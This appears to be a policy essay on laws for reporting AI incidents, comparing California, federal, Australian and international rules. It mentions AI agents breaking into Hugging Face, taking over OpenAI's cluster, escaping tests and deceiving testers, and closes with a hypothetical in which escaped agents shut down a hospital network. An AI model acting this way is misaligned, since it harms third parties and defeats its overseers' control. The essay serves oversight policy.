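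Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July attack. He is probably right. The earlier bill, which OpenAI opposed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Such incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

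### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company proposes that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

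The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but the next accident may happen entirely inside one company. It would not clearly cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own cluster a week later, because no third party was involved, and it would leave out a model that deceives its testers without breaking into anything.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on what the government needs to learn. Developers would report theft of weights and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. An agency could adjust the list by regulation as some events became familiar. To limit the burden, developers could submit most reports at regular intervals and, during an emergency, send a brief notice first. Arnold and Llerena also want officials to have investigative powers, which would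 have made the largest difference in July.

A wider list of reportable incidents need not overwhelm officials, because only a few companies train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if each company had a model escape or a serious security failure every week, a small office could read the reports. Arnold and Llerena also propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that developers cannot avoid the duty to report by not looking for risks.

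California may move in this direction. On 18 November, the governor announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Gillian Hadfield, who signed the first IDAIS statements, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations. The legislature would have to turn most of them into law.

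The Carnegie Endowment and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) published assessments of the state laws that autumn, and their views overlap despite their different politics. AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and because disclosure holds developers to their own safety commitments. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, likewise call SB 53 a critical first step and worry about locking in bad rules too early.

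Ziosi and colleagues disagree with AEI about what has to accompany disclosure. They argue that the government must be able to verify what companies tell it, and that California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. AEI puts more weight on companies' published promises. The July attack supports Ziosi and colleagues on this point, because OpenAI was unusually open about it and outsiders still could not establish what the company had known in May. But AEI's warning about detailed rules applies to the governor's new recommendations, since baseline standards written for today's models could be out of date within a year.

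### Washington and Canberra

No federal law requires American developers to report AI incidents. The pending FRONTIER Act would impose federal duties on developers and displace state laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. One flaw in the draft is that its parts are not tied together, so if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, for example on free-speech grounds, the ban on state rules could survive with nothing to replace those rules.

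California and New York can already accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule in place of one made under their own. New York would still receive a copy at the same time as the federal government, but California might not receive anything.

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government set aside the mandatory guardrails it had proposed a year earlier and chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. It now plans to create a regulator, but until parliament gives that body powers, Australian developers have no general duty to report AI incidents.

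### Between governments

The Venice signatories wanted national authorities to commit to incident reporting and contingency plans, and an international body to bring those authorities together. Parts of this exist, but none requires one government to tell another about an AI incident.

The OECD's 29-question form would let Japan and France describe the same event in the same way, but no country has to use it or send the completed form anywhere. The G7's voluntary reporting framework, which the OECD runs, collects companies' descriptions of how they manage risks and incidents in general, so it would not have produced an account of what happened in July.

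The safety institutes come closer to the authorities that the signatories had in mind. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched an international network in November 2024. The network, since renamed to emphasise measurement and evaluation, compares testing methods and runs joint tests. China, whose participation made the Venice statement unusual, is not a member. Most of the institutes cannot require incident reports in their own countries, so they have little to pass on.

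The UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. China and almost every other country took part, but the meeting produced only a summary of views. It created no duty to report incidents and no permanent body to receive reports. In their October letter, some 400 researchers proposed an international registry of security incidents, which shows that they did not think the Dialogue had settled the matter.

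Legislation also limits with whom officials can share information. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed a suitable agreement, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include foreign ones. California's SB 53 names only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as recipients. A report filed in California, where much of the industry is based, could therefore reach the Commission only if the federal government chose to forward it.

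Governments have agreed on a better system for nuclear accidents. In April 1986, Sweden detected the Chernobyl disaster before the Soviet Union admitted it. Within five months, states adopted a convention on early notification, which requires a country to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and any state that may be affected about a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders. A similar convention for AI would be harder to enforce, because a break-in leaves no radiation for other countries to detect, and the government concerned may not know about it until a company reports it. The convention would therefore depend on national laws that require companies to report incidents, including those that have not yet hurt anyone.

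Suppose Larkspur's agents escape from a test in California and shut down a hospital network in Nairobi for a day, and no patient is harmed. Unless the agents deceived Larkspur in a way that meets every condition of the fourth clause, the company does not have to report the incident to California. If it reports anyway, Cal OES may send the report to the US federal government, which may contact Kenya's government. Kenya belongs to the network of institutes, but membership gives it no right to Larkspur's logs, and there is no agreed plan for who should shut the agents down.
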